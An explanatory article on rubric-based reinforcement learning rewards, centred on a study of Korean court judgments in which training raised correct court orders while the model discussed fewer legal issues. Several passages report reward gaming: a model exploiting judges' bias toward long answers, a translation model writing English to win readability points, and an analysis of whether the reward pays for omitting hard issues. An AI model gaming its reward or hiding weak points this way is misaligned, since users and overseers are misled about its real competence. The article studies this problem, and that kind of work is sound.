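# Reinforcement learning on rubric rewards: when final answers improve and fewer issues are discussed

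## How a rubric becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, each response gets a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For a maths problem with a known solution, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with the right one. Legal, medical and scientific questions often require more than a right answer, so researchers increasingly score responses to them with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria a response meets.

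A correct final answer may be too little to ask of a model. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sue the insurer after a death. The insurer has to pay only if the death was an accident that was sudden, fortuitous and external, and the court dismisses the claim. Two models could both predict the dismissal, one after working through all three conditions and the other after discussing only whether the cause was external and finding that it was not.

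The short answer is logically enough, since the claim fails if any one condition fails. But it relies on the external cause, which is disputed. The deceased had fainted after drinking several times before, which suggests a medical condition, while a paramedic's report suggests choking. A lawyer who reads that evidence the other way has no further use for the short answer. The longer one lets her see whether the claim would still fail on another condition, and what the other side might argue. Lee and colleagues expect legal experts to find the fuller answer more useful, which seems right. Anyone supervising the model also has reason to prefer it. A model choosing between granting and dismissing a claim will often be right by luck, and a reward for the final answer alone would be the same for a lucky model and a competent one. A supervisor can look for the difference in the reasoning trace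 (the written reasoning before the final answer).

### From criteria to a score

Language models were trained with written criteria before anyone spoke of rubric rewards. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) start from Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a fixed set of principles guides an AI's feedback on responses to every prompt. Meanwhile, evaluation moved towards criteria for individual prompts. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe gives the example of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations for which physicians wrote a separate rubric per conversation. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used prompt-specific rubrics as the training reward. They presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and it is the usual reference for the method.

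A language model wrote the rubrics. For each prompt, it was given the question and a reference answer and told to write 7 to 20 criteria, each checkable on its own, and to label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a likely mistake). One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. Applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents are both Essential, explaining why a partial correction is safer is Important, and noting that the patient's base deficit indicates severe acidosis is Optional.

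On a 1,000-prompt part of HealthBench, a model trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for one trained on rubrics written without them and 34.8% for one trained on rubrics written by human experts. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", also did worse than prompt-specific criteria because it missed what the particular question required.

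Once the rubric exists, the judge reads the prompt and the response and returns a yes or a no on each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$; $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. If the weights are positive, dividing by their sum keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The formula remains common, and *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses the same weighted average.

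In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, with pitfalls reworded so that a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake. The bicarbonate rubric then has a total weight of 5.3. A response that meets only the two Essential criteria gets 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. A response that recommends the wrong dose but meets the other six criteria gets 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. Most doctors would rank the first response higher. A weighted sum lets a response make up for failing an important criterion by meeting several less important ones, and designers who want to prevent this need a different rule for combining the verdicts.

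Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric at once and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which is then rescaled. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with a judge that rated responses without any rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its advantage over a judge that had the reference answer but no rubric was small. However, a rating of 7 doesn't show how much the judge took off for a missing point, so a designer who cares about the balance between correctness and breadth loses the only written record of that balance.

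The exact weights may matter less than having a wide range of criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from the rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8% on the HealthBench subset, compared with 37.2% with the labels. When they kept only the Essential criteria, it scored 34.9%. These gaps are small and could partly be noise.

The reward depends on the judge as well as the rubric. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same medical rubrics under five different judges. HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. Switching from the worst judge to the best therefore raised the score about as much as training under the worst judge did. Responses also got longer. About 4% reached a 4,000-character limit before training, and 97% did after training with one of the judges,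 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues treat this as the model exploiting judges' known bias toward long responses, though longer responses may also meet more criteria. Either way, the result is a good reason to keep the training judge, which gives the reward, separate from the test judge, which scores the evaluation.

### Four measures on one example

In a court case, the natural criteria are the issues that the court had to decide. Lee and colleagues, who train a model this way using Korean judgments, have a grader check whether the response raises each issue and whether it reaches the court's conclusion on that issue. These two checks, together with a check of the final court order, are enough to compute four measures.

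Final-answer correctness is whether the end result matches the reference. Issue coverage is the share of relevant issues that the response raises, whether or not it decides them correctly. Issue correctness is the share of all relevant issues that the response both raises and decides correctly, so it cannot exceed issue coverage. Conditional correctness is the share of raised issues that the response decides correctly, which equals issue correctness divided by issue coverage.

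Two responses to a case with five issues might both predict the right order. The fuller one raises four of the issues and decides three correctly, while the shorter one raises two and decides both correctly.

| Measure | Fuller response | Shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | correct | correct |
| Issue coverage | 4/5 = 80% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Issue correctness | 3/5 = 60% | 2/5 = 40% |
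| Conditional correctness | 3/4 = 75% | 2/2 = 100% |

The shorter response scores higher on conditional correctness but lower on coverage and issue correctness. A model can reach 100% conditional correctness by leaving out every issue that is difficult for it, so a claim that training made a model's reasoning "more accurate" means little unless the reader knows which issues were counted.

A composite score adds the components into one number. Lee and colleagues give 5 points for the right final order, up to 2 for issue coverage and up to 3 for issue correctness. With five issues, raising an issue is worth 0.4 points and deciding it correctly is worth another 0.6. The fuller response therefore gets 5 + 1.6 + 1.8 = 8.4 points, and the shorter one gets 5 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 7.0. This is the earlier weighted sum on a ten-point scale.

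### The GRPO update

A score by itself changes nothing in the model. The step from scores to training is usually group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, proximal policy optimization, trains an additional network to estimate how well the model can expect to do, and then rewards responses that beat the estimate. GRPO does without that network. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, 16 in those of Gunjal and colleagues), and the group's own average serves as the standard. Each response $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage:

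$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes four responses to the five-issue case and they score 8, 6, 3 and 3. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.12. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.41, 0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. The update makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely, in proportion to their advantages. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model keep the changes small.

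Under Lee and colleagues' point scheme, each of these scores can arise in only one way. An 8 is a right order with three issues raised and correctly decided, a 6 is a right order with one such issue, and a 3 is a wrong order with three. Because the order is worth half of the points, the update reinforces a response that dealt with a single issue and makes two responses that each got three issues right less likely. This need not lower coverage over a whole training run, since the response reinforced most also got three issues right. But every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage, so a sound paragraph on one issue becomes less likely when it appears in a response with the wrong order.

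Comparing responses within the group also means that a component's contribution to learning depends on how much the responses differ on it, so its point value is a poor guide to that contribution. If all four responses had predicted the right order, the 5 points would have raised the mean by as much as they raised each score, and would have canceled out. Only the points for issues would then have determined which response to reinforce.

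The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose responses score almost the same. With scores of 8, 8, 8 and 7, the last response gets an advantage of −1.73, which is larger in magnitude than any in the example above, even though it scored only one point below the others. Some researchers drop the division for this reason. Doing so loses some of the signal from hard prompts where only a few responses succeed, and the model may learn the most from those prompts.

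### The other "coverage"

In much of the research on reinforcement learning, "coverage" means something else. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of many attempts. Coding researchers call this pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. One model in the paper's tests solved 15.9% of a set of software-repair tasks in a single attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. Pass@1 is average accuracy, and *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) explains that it can be high while coverage stays low if the model keeps succeeding on the same tasks.

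Researchers disagree about how training affects this kind of coverage. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on right-or-wrong rewards beat their untrained versions at one attempt but fell behind them when given many attempts. They concluded that the training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) re-examined nine public models and found that only one narrowly met a proper statistical test for such a crossover, before correction for multiple tests. Limits on response length had distorted the comparison by cutting off the untrained models more often. In Yang's own controlled runs, however, all four models trained with GRPO did fall behind the untrained one at around 200 attempts.

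Issue coverage is a property of a single response, so none of this directly concerns it. A model that always predicts the right order but discusses only one decisive condition per attempt has perfect pass@k and poor issue coverage. A model could also raise all five issues every time and still get the order wrong in all 250 attempts.

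## A study of court cases: more correct outcomes, fewer issues discussed

Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on their ten-point score for court cases and then measured each component separately. The trained model predicted the right court order in 52% of the test cases, up from 36% before training. It discussed 54% of the issues the courts had decided, down from 60%. The total score rose from 4.02 to 4.81, so a reader who saw only the total would not know that the model discussed fewer of the issues.

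### Turning judgments into issue trees

The study's dataset, LEGIT (short for "legal issue trees"), contains 24,406 judgments from Korean district courts, with 24,106 for training and 300 for testing. About 73% are civil cases, such as claims for unpaid loans, and the rest are administrative, such as challenges to tax bills. Lee and colleagues wanted cases in which the law determines the outcome, so they left out criminal cases, where a Korean judge can choose a sentence within a range, and any judgment containing terms like "negligence rate" or "compensation for damages". These exclusions make it reasonable to mark a predicted order as right or wrong, but the results may not carry over to disputes where the judge has discretion.

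The language model Gemini-2.0-Flash prepared the data. It first extracted the facts from each judgment and rewrote them as a neutral description of the case, which the trained model later received together with the plaintiff's claim. Gemini's instructions allowed only facts that the court had accepted, so the trained model did not have to decide which facts to accept, as a judge would.

Gemini-2.0-Flash then turned the judgment into a tree. The root contains the plaintiff's claim and the court's order. Each issue below the root contains the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion, and an issue that depends on narrower questions branches into those questions. The median case has seven issues.

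In one of the published examples, a company still owed a contractor 78 million won for building work. The company, by then insolvent, agreed with its landlord to cancel their debts to each other. The contractor asked the court to undo that agreement, because it left less money for the other creditors, and to make the landlord pay the 78 million. The court undid the agreement but refused the payment because the company owed the money, not the landlord. The tree has seven issues, including whether the contractor sued too late, whether the debt was older than the agreement, whether the agreement harmed other creditors and whether the landlord had acted in good faith.

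For a case with $N$ issues, the ten-point score can be written as

$$S = 5\,o + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i + \frac{3}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i$$

where $o$ is 1 if the predicted order is right, $c_i$ is 1 if the response raises issue $i$, and $d_i$ is 1 if it reaches the court's conclusion on that issue. All three are 0 otherwise. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, raised six of the seven issues in the contractor's case and missed only the time limit. It decided four correctly but wrongly predicted that the landlord would have to pay. Its score was 0 + 2 × 6/7 + 3 × 4/7, or 3.43.

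Orders are marked strictly. If the court awards part of a sum, the response has to give the exact amount and the date from which interest runs, but not how legal costs are split. Lee and colleagues gave the order half of the points because predicting it is the purpose of the task. They gave more points for deciding an issue than for raising it because deciding takes more precise reasoning. Both choices are defensible, but the only other weighting they trained on gave the order all of the points.

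The researchers corrected the 300 test cases by hand and left the training cases as Gemini-2.0-Flash had written them. In a sample of 50 training cases, they found 92% fully answerable, 6% partly answerable and 2% unanswerable. About 5% of the issues in the sample came from claims with no basis in the facts, which the court had rejected for lack of evidence. A model that sees only the facts would struggle to guess that anyone had made such a claim, so even an excellent response would often miss some issues.

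### How reliable the judges are

For each issue separately, the judge writes a short rationale and then answers the two questions about coverage and correctness. To check these answers, Lee and colleagues hired seven Korean lawyers and divided them into two groups. Both groups answered the same two questions about responses to 44 test cases, which had 300 issues in total.

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. The two groups of lawyers reached 0.87, which suggests that the rubrics are clear enough for experts to apply consistently. The GPT and Gemini models agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, with Gemini-2.0-Flash, the test judge, at the top of that range. The training judge, Gemma-3-27B, reached only 0.40, less than the smaller Gemma-3-12B at 0.53. The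 reward during training was therefore much less reliable than the final evaluation.

These figures are for the total score, half of which depends on the court order, so a judge could do fairly well by recognizing correct orders even if it was poor at telling whether a response raised an issue. Agreement on individual issues is weaker. Lee and colleagues labeled each issue "not covered", "covered and incorrect" or "covered and correct", and computed an F1 score averaged over the three labels, where 100% is perfect agreement. The lawyers scored 71% against each other, and Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 62% against one of the groups.

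Most of the test judge's errors were giving credit for issues that the lawyers had marked as missing from the responses. The two groups of lawyers agreed that 131 of the 300 issues were missing. When Lee and colleagues compared the judge, Gemini-2.0-Flash, with one group, it gave credit for roughly 80 of the about 145 issues that the group had marked as missing. It rarely marked an issue as missing when the lawyers had given credit for it. The lawyers were not especially strict, since their instructions told them to accept any legally equivalent argument. The model often accepted a legal concept that was similar to the right one but different in law.

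The coverage rates of 60% and 54% are therefore probably both too high. The fall between them could still be real, and even larger than it looks, because a lenient judge will give credit for some issues the model has stopped raising. But the lawyers graded responses from 12 other models, all off-the-shelf, and none from the trained model. If training changed how the model writes, the judge might be more or less lenient toward it than before.

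Judging issue by issue still works much better than asking for one overall rating. For comparison, Lee and colleagues gave the training judge and the test judge the full court judgment and asked them to rate each response from 0 to 10. Agreement between the two judges was 0.22 with these ratings and 0.66 with the issue rubrics.

### Coverage without any training

Models missed many issues even before being trained on this reward. Lee and colleagues tested 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4.1 had the highest total, 5.71, and raised 71% of the issues. Gemma-3-4B, the model they later trained, came last.

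In the insurance case from the start of the paper, two models wrongly predicted that the insurer would have to pay, but for different reasons. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a Korean model, never divided the question of whether the death was an insured accident into its separate conditions. It reasoned that a death of undetermined cause can generally count as an accident. OpenAI's o3 raised every issue, but it relied on the paramedic's notes and concluded that the man had choked. A score for the order alone would be zero for both. The issue scores show that o3 found the right questions but misjudged the cause of death, and therefore also whether the insurer had to pay.

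Coverage was also lower in cases with more issues. Lee and colleagues called the quarter of cases with the fewest issues easy and the quarter with the most issues hard, and they published component scores for four untrained models. GPT-4.1 raised 79% of the issues in easy cases and 63% in hard ones, and coverage for the other three models dropped by 17 to 19 percentage points. But the models decided the issues they raised about equally well in both groups. Conditional correctness, which can be calculated from the same scores, differed by less than four points for every model.

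The same four models also raised far fewer of the issues several levels down the tree than of those near the root. When they did raise a deep issue, they were more likely to decide it correctly than an issue near the root. This makes sense because a deep issue is often a narrow question of fact, such as whether a debt was older than an agreement, while a conclusion near the root depends on everything below it.

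If Gemma-3-4B follows this pattern and merely stopped raising deep issues, it would lose some of its easier points, and its conditional correctness would tend to fall. Lee and colleagues did not break down the results after training by depth or difficulty, so it is unclear which issues the model stopped raising.

### The training run

Gemma-3-4B is an open-weight Google model with four billion parameters. For each training case, it wrote eight responses, which Gemma-3-27B scored for the GRPO update. The model raised fewer issues after training, even though the study's standard prompt included an instruction to examine possible arguments, defenses and counterarguments thoroughly.

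The reward was the ten-point score, minus 5 points for degenerate text, such as repeated phrases or a switch into another language. Responses could be up to 4,096 tokens long.

Training took 41.6 hours on eight A100 GPUs, four of which ran the judge. The settings list a check every 20 steps and an early stop of 60 steps. This probably means that training stopped after 60 steps without improvement, since 60 steps in total would be very few for such a long run. The training judge also computed the validation score. If the stopping rule used the composite score, as seems likely, training could have continued while coverage steadily fell, as long as the total kept rising.

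Lee and colleagues did the run only once because of the cost. The total still improved when they used a different judge for the final test, which is some evidence that the gain is real.

### What changed

The table gives the average points on the 300 test cases, and also shows each component as a share of its maximum. Conditional correctness here is a ratio of two averages, so computing the ratio for each case and then averaging could give a somewhat different figure.

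| Component | Untrained | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness (of 5) | 1.82 (36%) | 2.61 (52%) | +0.79 |
| Issue coverage (of 2) | 1.19 (60%) | 1.07 (54%) | −0.12 |
| Issue correctness (of 3) | 1.00 (33%) | 1.13 (38%) | +0.13 |
| Total (of 10) | 4.02 | 4.81 | +0.79 |
| Conditional correctness | 56% | 70% | |

The gain on the court order equals the net gain. The two issue components carried half of the available points, and the model's combined score on them was 2.19 before training and 2.20 after, because a small gain in correctness made up for a small loss in coverage.

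In a case with seven issues, these averages mean that the trained model raises about 3.7 issues, compared with 4.2 for the untrained model. It decides more issues correctly (2.6 instead of 2.3) and fewer wrongly (1.1 instead of 1.8). Whether this is an improvement depends on the user. Someone who would rely on the response without checking it should prefer the trained model, because it makes fewer mistakes. A lawyer who checks every point herself and mainly wants to know which issues might decide the dispute could reasonably prefer the untrained one.

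Some of the rise in conditional correctness from 56% to 70% could come from leaving out difficult issues. If the only change had been that the model stopped raising 6% of all issues, all of which it had been deciding wrongly, issue correctness would have stayed at 33% and conditional correctness would have risen to 62%. The rest of the rise requires more correct decisions, so if the averages are accurate, the model seems to have become better at deciding issues as well as more selective.

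The trained four-billion-parameter model nearly matched GPT-4.1, the best model in the study, on two measures. Its final-answer correctness was 52%, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1, and its conditional correctness was 70%, compared with 73%. But it raised 54% of the issues, compared with 71% for GPT-4.1, and correctly decided 38% of all issues, compared with 52%.

Among untrained models, responses with higher issue scores were much more likely to have the right order, and Lee and colleagues suggest that better reasoning causes better predictions. If that were the only cause, the 16-point gain in correct orders should have come with a clear gain in issue points, but issue points barely rose. The reasoning may still have improved in ways the total doesn't reflect, since the model made fewer mistakes on the issues it did raise. The model may also have learned things about court orders that have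 little to do with the listed issues, such as how courts usually word them or when interest usually starts. The published scores aren't enough to determine how much either explanation contributed.

Lee and colleagues think the model learned to avoid uncertain issues because a mistake on one tends to undermine the conclusions that depend on that issue. They did not test this explanation. With a single run and 300 cases, part of the six-point fall in coverage could also be noise. The trained model's total is reported as 4.77 in an appendix but 4.81 in the main results. This difference of 0.04 is small relative to the total, but it is a third of the size of the change in coverage.

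### Retrieved law raised coverage instead

The study also tested whether adding legal texts to the prompt would improve Gemma-3-4B without training. In the ideal version, the model received every statute and precedent that the judgment cited. In a more realistic version, BM25, a keyword search method, picked ten texts based on the facts and the claim.

| Gemma-3-4B | Final-answer correctness | Issue coverage | Issue correctness | Total | Conditional correctness |
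|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no added law | 1.82 (36%) | 1.19 (60%) | 1.00 (33%) | 4.02 | 56% |
| With law found by BM25 | 1.99 (40%) | 1.27 (64%) | 1.16 (39%) | 4.42 | 61% |
| With the law the court cited | 1.94 (39%) | 1.45 (73%) | 1.24 (41%) | 4.63 | 57% |
| After training, no added law | 2.61 (52%) | 1.07 (54%) | 1.13 (38%) | 4.81 | 70% |

With the cited law, the model's total was close to the trained model's, but about 0.5 of its 0.61-point gain came from the issue components and only 0.12 from the order. Coverage rose by 13 points and conditional correctness barely changed, so the model raised more issues and decided them about as well as before. The two methods' totals differed by 0.18 points, even though the model with the cited law discussed nearly three-quarters of the issues and the trained model discussed about half.

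The cited law is an unusually strong hint. If a judgment cites the statute on time limits, the model can infer that someone argued about a time limit. Nobody could retrieve these texts so reliably for a case that a court has not yet decided. For GPT-4.1, the same hint raised coverage from 71% to 84% and conditional correctness from 73% to 80%, so a stronger model may also be able to use the law to decide issues more accurately.

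More surprisingly, the BM25 search found only about 4% of the law that the courts had cited, yet the total still rose by 0.40. Lee and colleagues conjecture that any related legal text prompts the model to reason more like a lawyer. Ten mostly wrong texts gave slightly higher issue correctness than 41.6 hours of training did (39% compared with 38%), and coverage rose instead of falling. But retrieval does not always raise coverage. With mContriever, which matches texts by meaning, the coverage score was essentially unchanged, going from 1.19 to 1.20.

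Lee and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary and suggest combining them, but they did not test the combination. Retrieved law might restore the coverage lost in training, but a model trained this way might also ignore many of the issues covered by the retrieved law.

### Rewarding only the order

In a second training run, the same model received 10 points for the right order and nothing for issues. The other settings, including the deduction for degenerate text, stayed the same. The run took 18.6 hours, less than half as long as the run with the composite score, where the judge also had to check every issue.

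The resulting model scored 4.31 in total. It did worse on issues than the model trained on the composite score, as expected, since it was never rewarded for them. Lee and colleagues report that it also predicted fewer orders correctly. They conclude that in law, rewarding the quality of the reasoning leads to better outcomes than rewarding the outcome alone.

That may be right, and there is a plausible mechanism. When all eight responses to a case get the order wrong, a reward for the order alone gives them equal scores, apart from the deduction for degenerate text, so GRPO has nothing else to reinforce. Such cases are probably common, since the untrained model gets only 36% of orders right. In these cases, the composite score can still be higher for the responses that handled the issues best. But the comparison is between two single runs, and another pair might give a different result.

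The coverage score from this second run would be the most useful number for explaining why coverage fell. If coverage fell just as much without any points for issues, the way the composite score rewards issues could hardly be the cause. The appendix reports only the total and that fewer orders were correct, so coverage could have risen or fallen. If the model averaged 2.0 points on the order, it would have 2.31 on issues, slightly more than the untrained model's 2.19, but if it averaged 2.4, it would have only 1.91.

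## Checking whether a reward pays for leaving issues out

Lee and colleagues think the trained model avoids uncertain issues because a mistake on one can lead to errors in the conclusions that depend on it. The models they tested got those conclusions wrong more often after deciding an issue wrongly than after leaving it out. If they are right, the reward encourages leaving issues out, and a designer could discover this before starting a training run.

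The ten-point score has no deduction for raising an issue. In a case with seven issues, the median number, a response gets 2/7 of a point for raising an issue and another 3/7 for deciding it correctly. If it raises the issue but decides it wrongly, it still gets the 2/7. Leaving an issue out can therefore increase the reward only if raising it loses points elsewhere.

A mistake could cost points on the issue directly above it in the tree. But that issue's conclusion is worth only 0.43 points, so the mistake would have to lower the chance of getting it right by more than 67 percentage points to cancel the 0.29. None of the gaps in the study's data is that large. The court order is worth 5 points, so a much smaller effect on the order would be enough, and any real incentive to omit issues almost certainly runs through it. (Long responses carry some risk of their own. They have more room for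 the repeated phrases that cost 5 points, and they are more likely to reach the token limit before stating an order.)

### How likely a correct decision has to be

Lee and colleagues do not calculate when raising an issue increases the expected reward, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They measured how often a model correctly decided the parent issues it had raised, which are issues that branch into narrower sub-issues. The last column of the table, which is not in their paper, gives the chance of a correct decision above which raising a sub-issue would increase the expected reward.

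| Model | Parent correct, no sub-issue raised | Parent correct, some sub-issues raised but wrong | Parent correct, all raised sub-issues right | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 34% | 92% | 27% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45% | 26% | 94% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 29% | 91% | 20% |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 46% | 21% | 88% | 26% |

Gemma-3-12B is the closest relative of the trained model, Gemma-3-4B, which Lee and colleagues left out of this analysis. Suppose a case has seven issues, one of them bears directly on the order, and the percentages for Gemma-3-12B are the chances of getting the order right. Leaving the issue out then earns an average of 5 × 0.49 = 2.45 points. If the model raises it and has a chance $q$ of deciding it correctly, the average is

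$$\frac{2}{7}+\frac{3}{7}q+5\,[0.91q+0.29(1-q)] = 1.74+3.53q$$

The two are equal when $q$ = 0.71/3.53, or about 0.20. In general, with $N$ issues and chances $a$, $b$ and $g$ of a right order after omitting the issue, deciding it wrongly and deciding it correctly, the break-even is

$$q^*=\frac{5(a-b)-2/N}{5(g-b)+3/N}$$

The untrained Gemma-3-4B correctly decided 56% of the issues it raised. At that rate, raising an issue earns 3.71 points on average, 1.26 more than leaving it out. A mistake can do more harm than an omission, as Lee and colleagues say, but raising issues is still the better policy here because a correct decision helps more than a mistake hurts. On these figures, the model should leave out an issue only when it has less than a one-in-five chance of deciding it correctly.

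Some issues are probably that hard. The instructions for the lawyers who graded responses distinguish issues that require an exact amount or date from those that only require accepting or rejecting an argument. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no issue will be right about half the time, so it would fall below 20% only if something systematically misled it, as the paramedic's notes may have misled o3 in the insurance case. Falling below 20% is much easier on an exact sum or the start date for interest. If the reward favors omission at these rates, issues about amounts and dates should be among the first to disappear, and anyone with the trained model's responses could check this.

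Under the formula, removing the points for issues raises the break-even for Gemma-3-12B from 20% to 32%, so a reward for the order alone should encourage omission more than the composite score does. The break-even also rises with the number of issues in a case, from zero with two issues to 28% with twenty, because each issue is then worth fewer points. Coverage should therefore fall most in the cases with the most issues, provided that a single issue matters as much to the order in those cases as in cases with few.

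### Why 20% could be too low or too high

Some parents in the group with wrong sub-issues also had sub-issues that the model decided correctly, which makes a mistake look less harmful than it is. Lee and colleagues give a finer breakdown in an appendix, based on about 700 parent issues for Gemma-3-12B. When the model raised 20–40% of the sub-issues, it decided the parent correctly 17% of the time if it got almost none of those right, and 79% of the time if it got them right. Using 17% and 79% in place of 29% and 91% raises the break-even to 37%, but the new figures come from groups of only 29 parents each.

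The comparison with raising no sub-issues is also odd, since a model that leaves out one issue usually still discusses others. The same breakdown allows a closer comparison:

- When Gemma-3-12B raised 60–80% of the sub-issues and got nearly all of those right, it decided the parent correctly 95% of the time (58 parents).
- When it raised more than 80% but got only 60–80% right, the figure was 79% (34 parents).
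- When it raised more than 80% and got more than 80% right, it was 91% (153 parents).

For a model that handles the other sub-issues well, these are roughly the results of leaving one out, getting it wrong and getting it right. The break-even is then 50%, and it ranges from 43% to 59% across the four models. Gemma-3-4B decided 56% of raised issues correctly, which is close to the break-even, so leaving out many ordinary issues could increase the reward. However, the difference between 95% and 91% may well be noise, and if both figures were 91%, the break-even would be 31%.

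Difficulty works in the other direction, because confusing evidence can make a model get both a sub-issue and its parent issue wrong, even if neither mistake causes the other. Differences in difficulty could produce the whole pattern. Suppose the model decides the parent issue correctly in 95% of easy cases and 15% of hard ones, regardless of how it handles the sub-issues. If easy cases make up 95% of the group with all raised sub-issues right, 43% of the group with none raised and 18% of the group with mistakes, the model decides the parent issue correctly in 91%, 49% and 29% of cases, respectively. These rates match the published figures for Gemma-3-12B, even though leaving out a sub-issue has no effect on the parent decision in this example.

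The number of issues is probably not the main source of this problem, since models were about equally good at deciding the issues they raised in cases with few and many issues. Conflicting evidence, as in the insurance case, is a more likely source. If only half of each gap were causal, the break-even for Gemma-3-12B would be 11% instead of 20%. If a mistake lowered the chance of a right order by less than 6 percentage points compared with an omission, raising the issue would always increase the expected reward.

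The published figures are therefore consistent with either a strong incentive to omit issues or no incentive. Comparing responses to the same case would give a better estimate because it holds the case's difficulty fixed. This comparison is also the one that matters for training, since GRPO compares responses to the same case.

### How much each component counts

A reward can also fail to protect coverage because the points for coverage have little influence on training. Under GRPO, a component's influence, or effective weight, is its contribution to the differences in reward between responses to the same case.

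Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how closely each component of a summed reward tracks the GRPO advantage. For a large group, the correlation between component $R_i$ and the advantage $A$ is

$$\text{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the component's standard deviation, $\sigma$ is that of the total reward, and $X_i$ is the sum of the component's covariances with the others. A component that varies a lot dominates the advantage unless the others vary with it.

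In one experiment, researchers trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more between responses, which gave readability more influence on training, although nobody had intended that. After GRPO training, all three models' outputs were more readable but less accurate. One of the models, a Llama model, sometimes wrote simple English with no Japanese characters, which earned a readability score of 0.99 out of 1.

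The same calculation for the court score needs only the untrained model's average rates. It got 36.4% of orders right, raised 59.5% of issues and correctly decided 33.3%. Suppose that these rates apply to every case, that there are seven issues, and that the model's success on one issue is unrelated to its success on the others or on the order. The variances are

- 5² × 0.364 × 0.636 = 5.79 for the order,
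- (3/7)² × 7 × 0.333 × 0.667 = 0.29 for issue correctness, and
- (2/7)² × 7 × 0.595 × 0.405 = 0.14 for issue coverage.

The order accounts for 93% of the sum, issue correctness for 5% and issue coverage for 2%. The gap arises mainly because the issue scores are averaged over seven issues, so chance highs and lows largely cancel out, while the order is scored all or nothing.

Issue coverage and issue correctness also overlap, with a covariance of 0.12, because a response cannot decide an issue correctly without raising it. Including this covariance makes the shares about 90% for the order, 6% for issue correctness and 4% for issue coverage. Their correlations with the advantage are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.27, respectively.

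| | Order | Issue correctness | Issue coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the points | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of the variance, ignoring overlap | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Share of the variance, including overlap | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Share when all responses get the same order | 0% | 61% | 39% |

This kind of imbalance is not unusual. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which analyzes GRPO with several rewards, gives an example in which one of three reward components accounts for about 91% of the total variance because its scale is larger.

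The shares for the court score depend heavily on the assumption that issues are independent. Some responses are probably thorough throughout and others brief throughout, which would make the issue scores vary more. In the extreme case where a response raises all seven issues or none, and decides all of them correctly or none, the order's share falls to 56%. Real responses presumably fall between this extreme and independence. The order's share also rises with the number of issues. If issues are independent, it is 79% with three issues and 96% with twenty, so the reward protects coverage less in cases with more issues.

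Effective weight also includes noise. If the judge marks an order right in one response and wrong in an equivalent one, the 5-point difference adds to the order's variance but doesn't teach the model anything useful. The training judge in the court study agreed only weakly with lawyers on the total score, so part of the order's large share may be noise.

### When every response gets the same order

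When all eight responses to a case get the order right, or all eight get it wrong, their rewards can differ only in the points for issues. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) analyzes a similar situation for a reward that combines accuracy with diversity.

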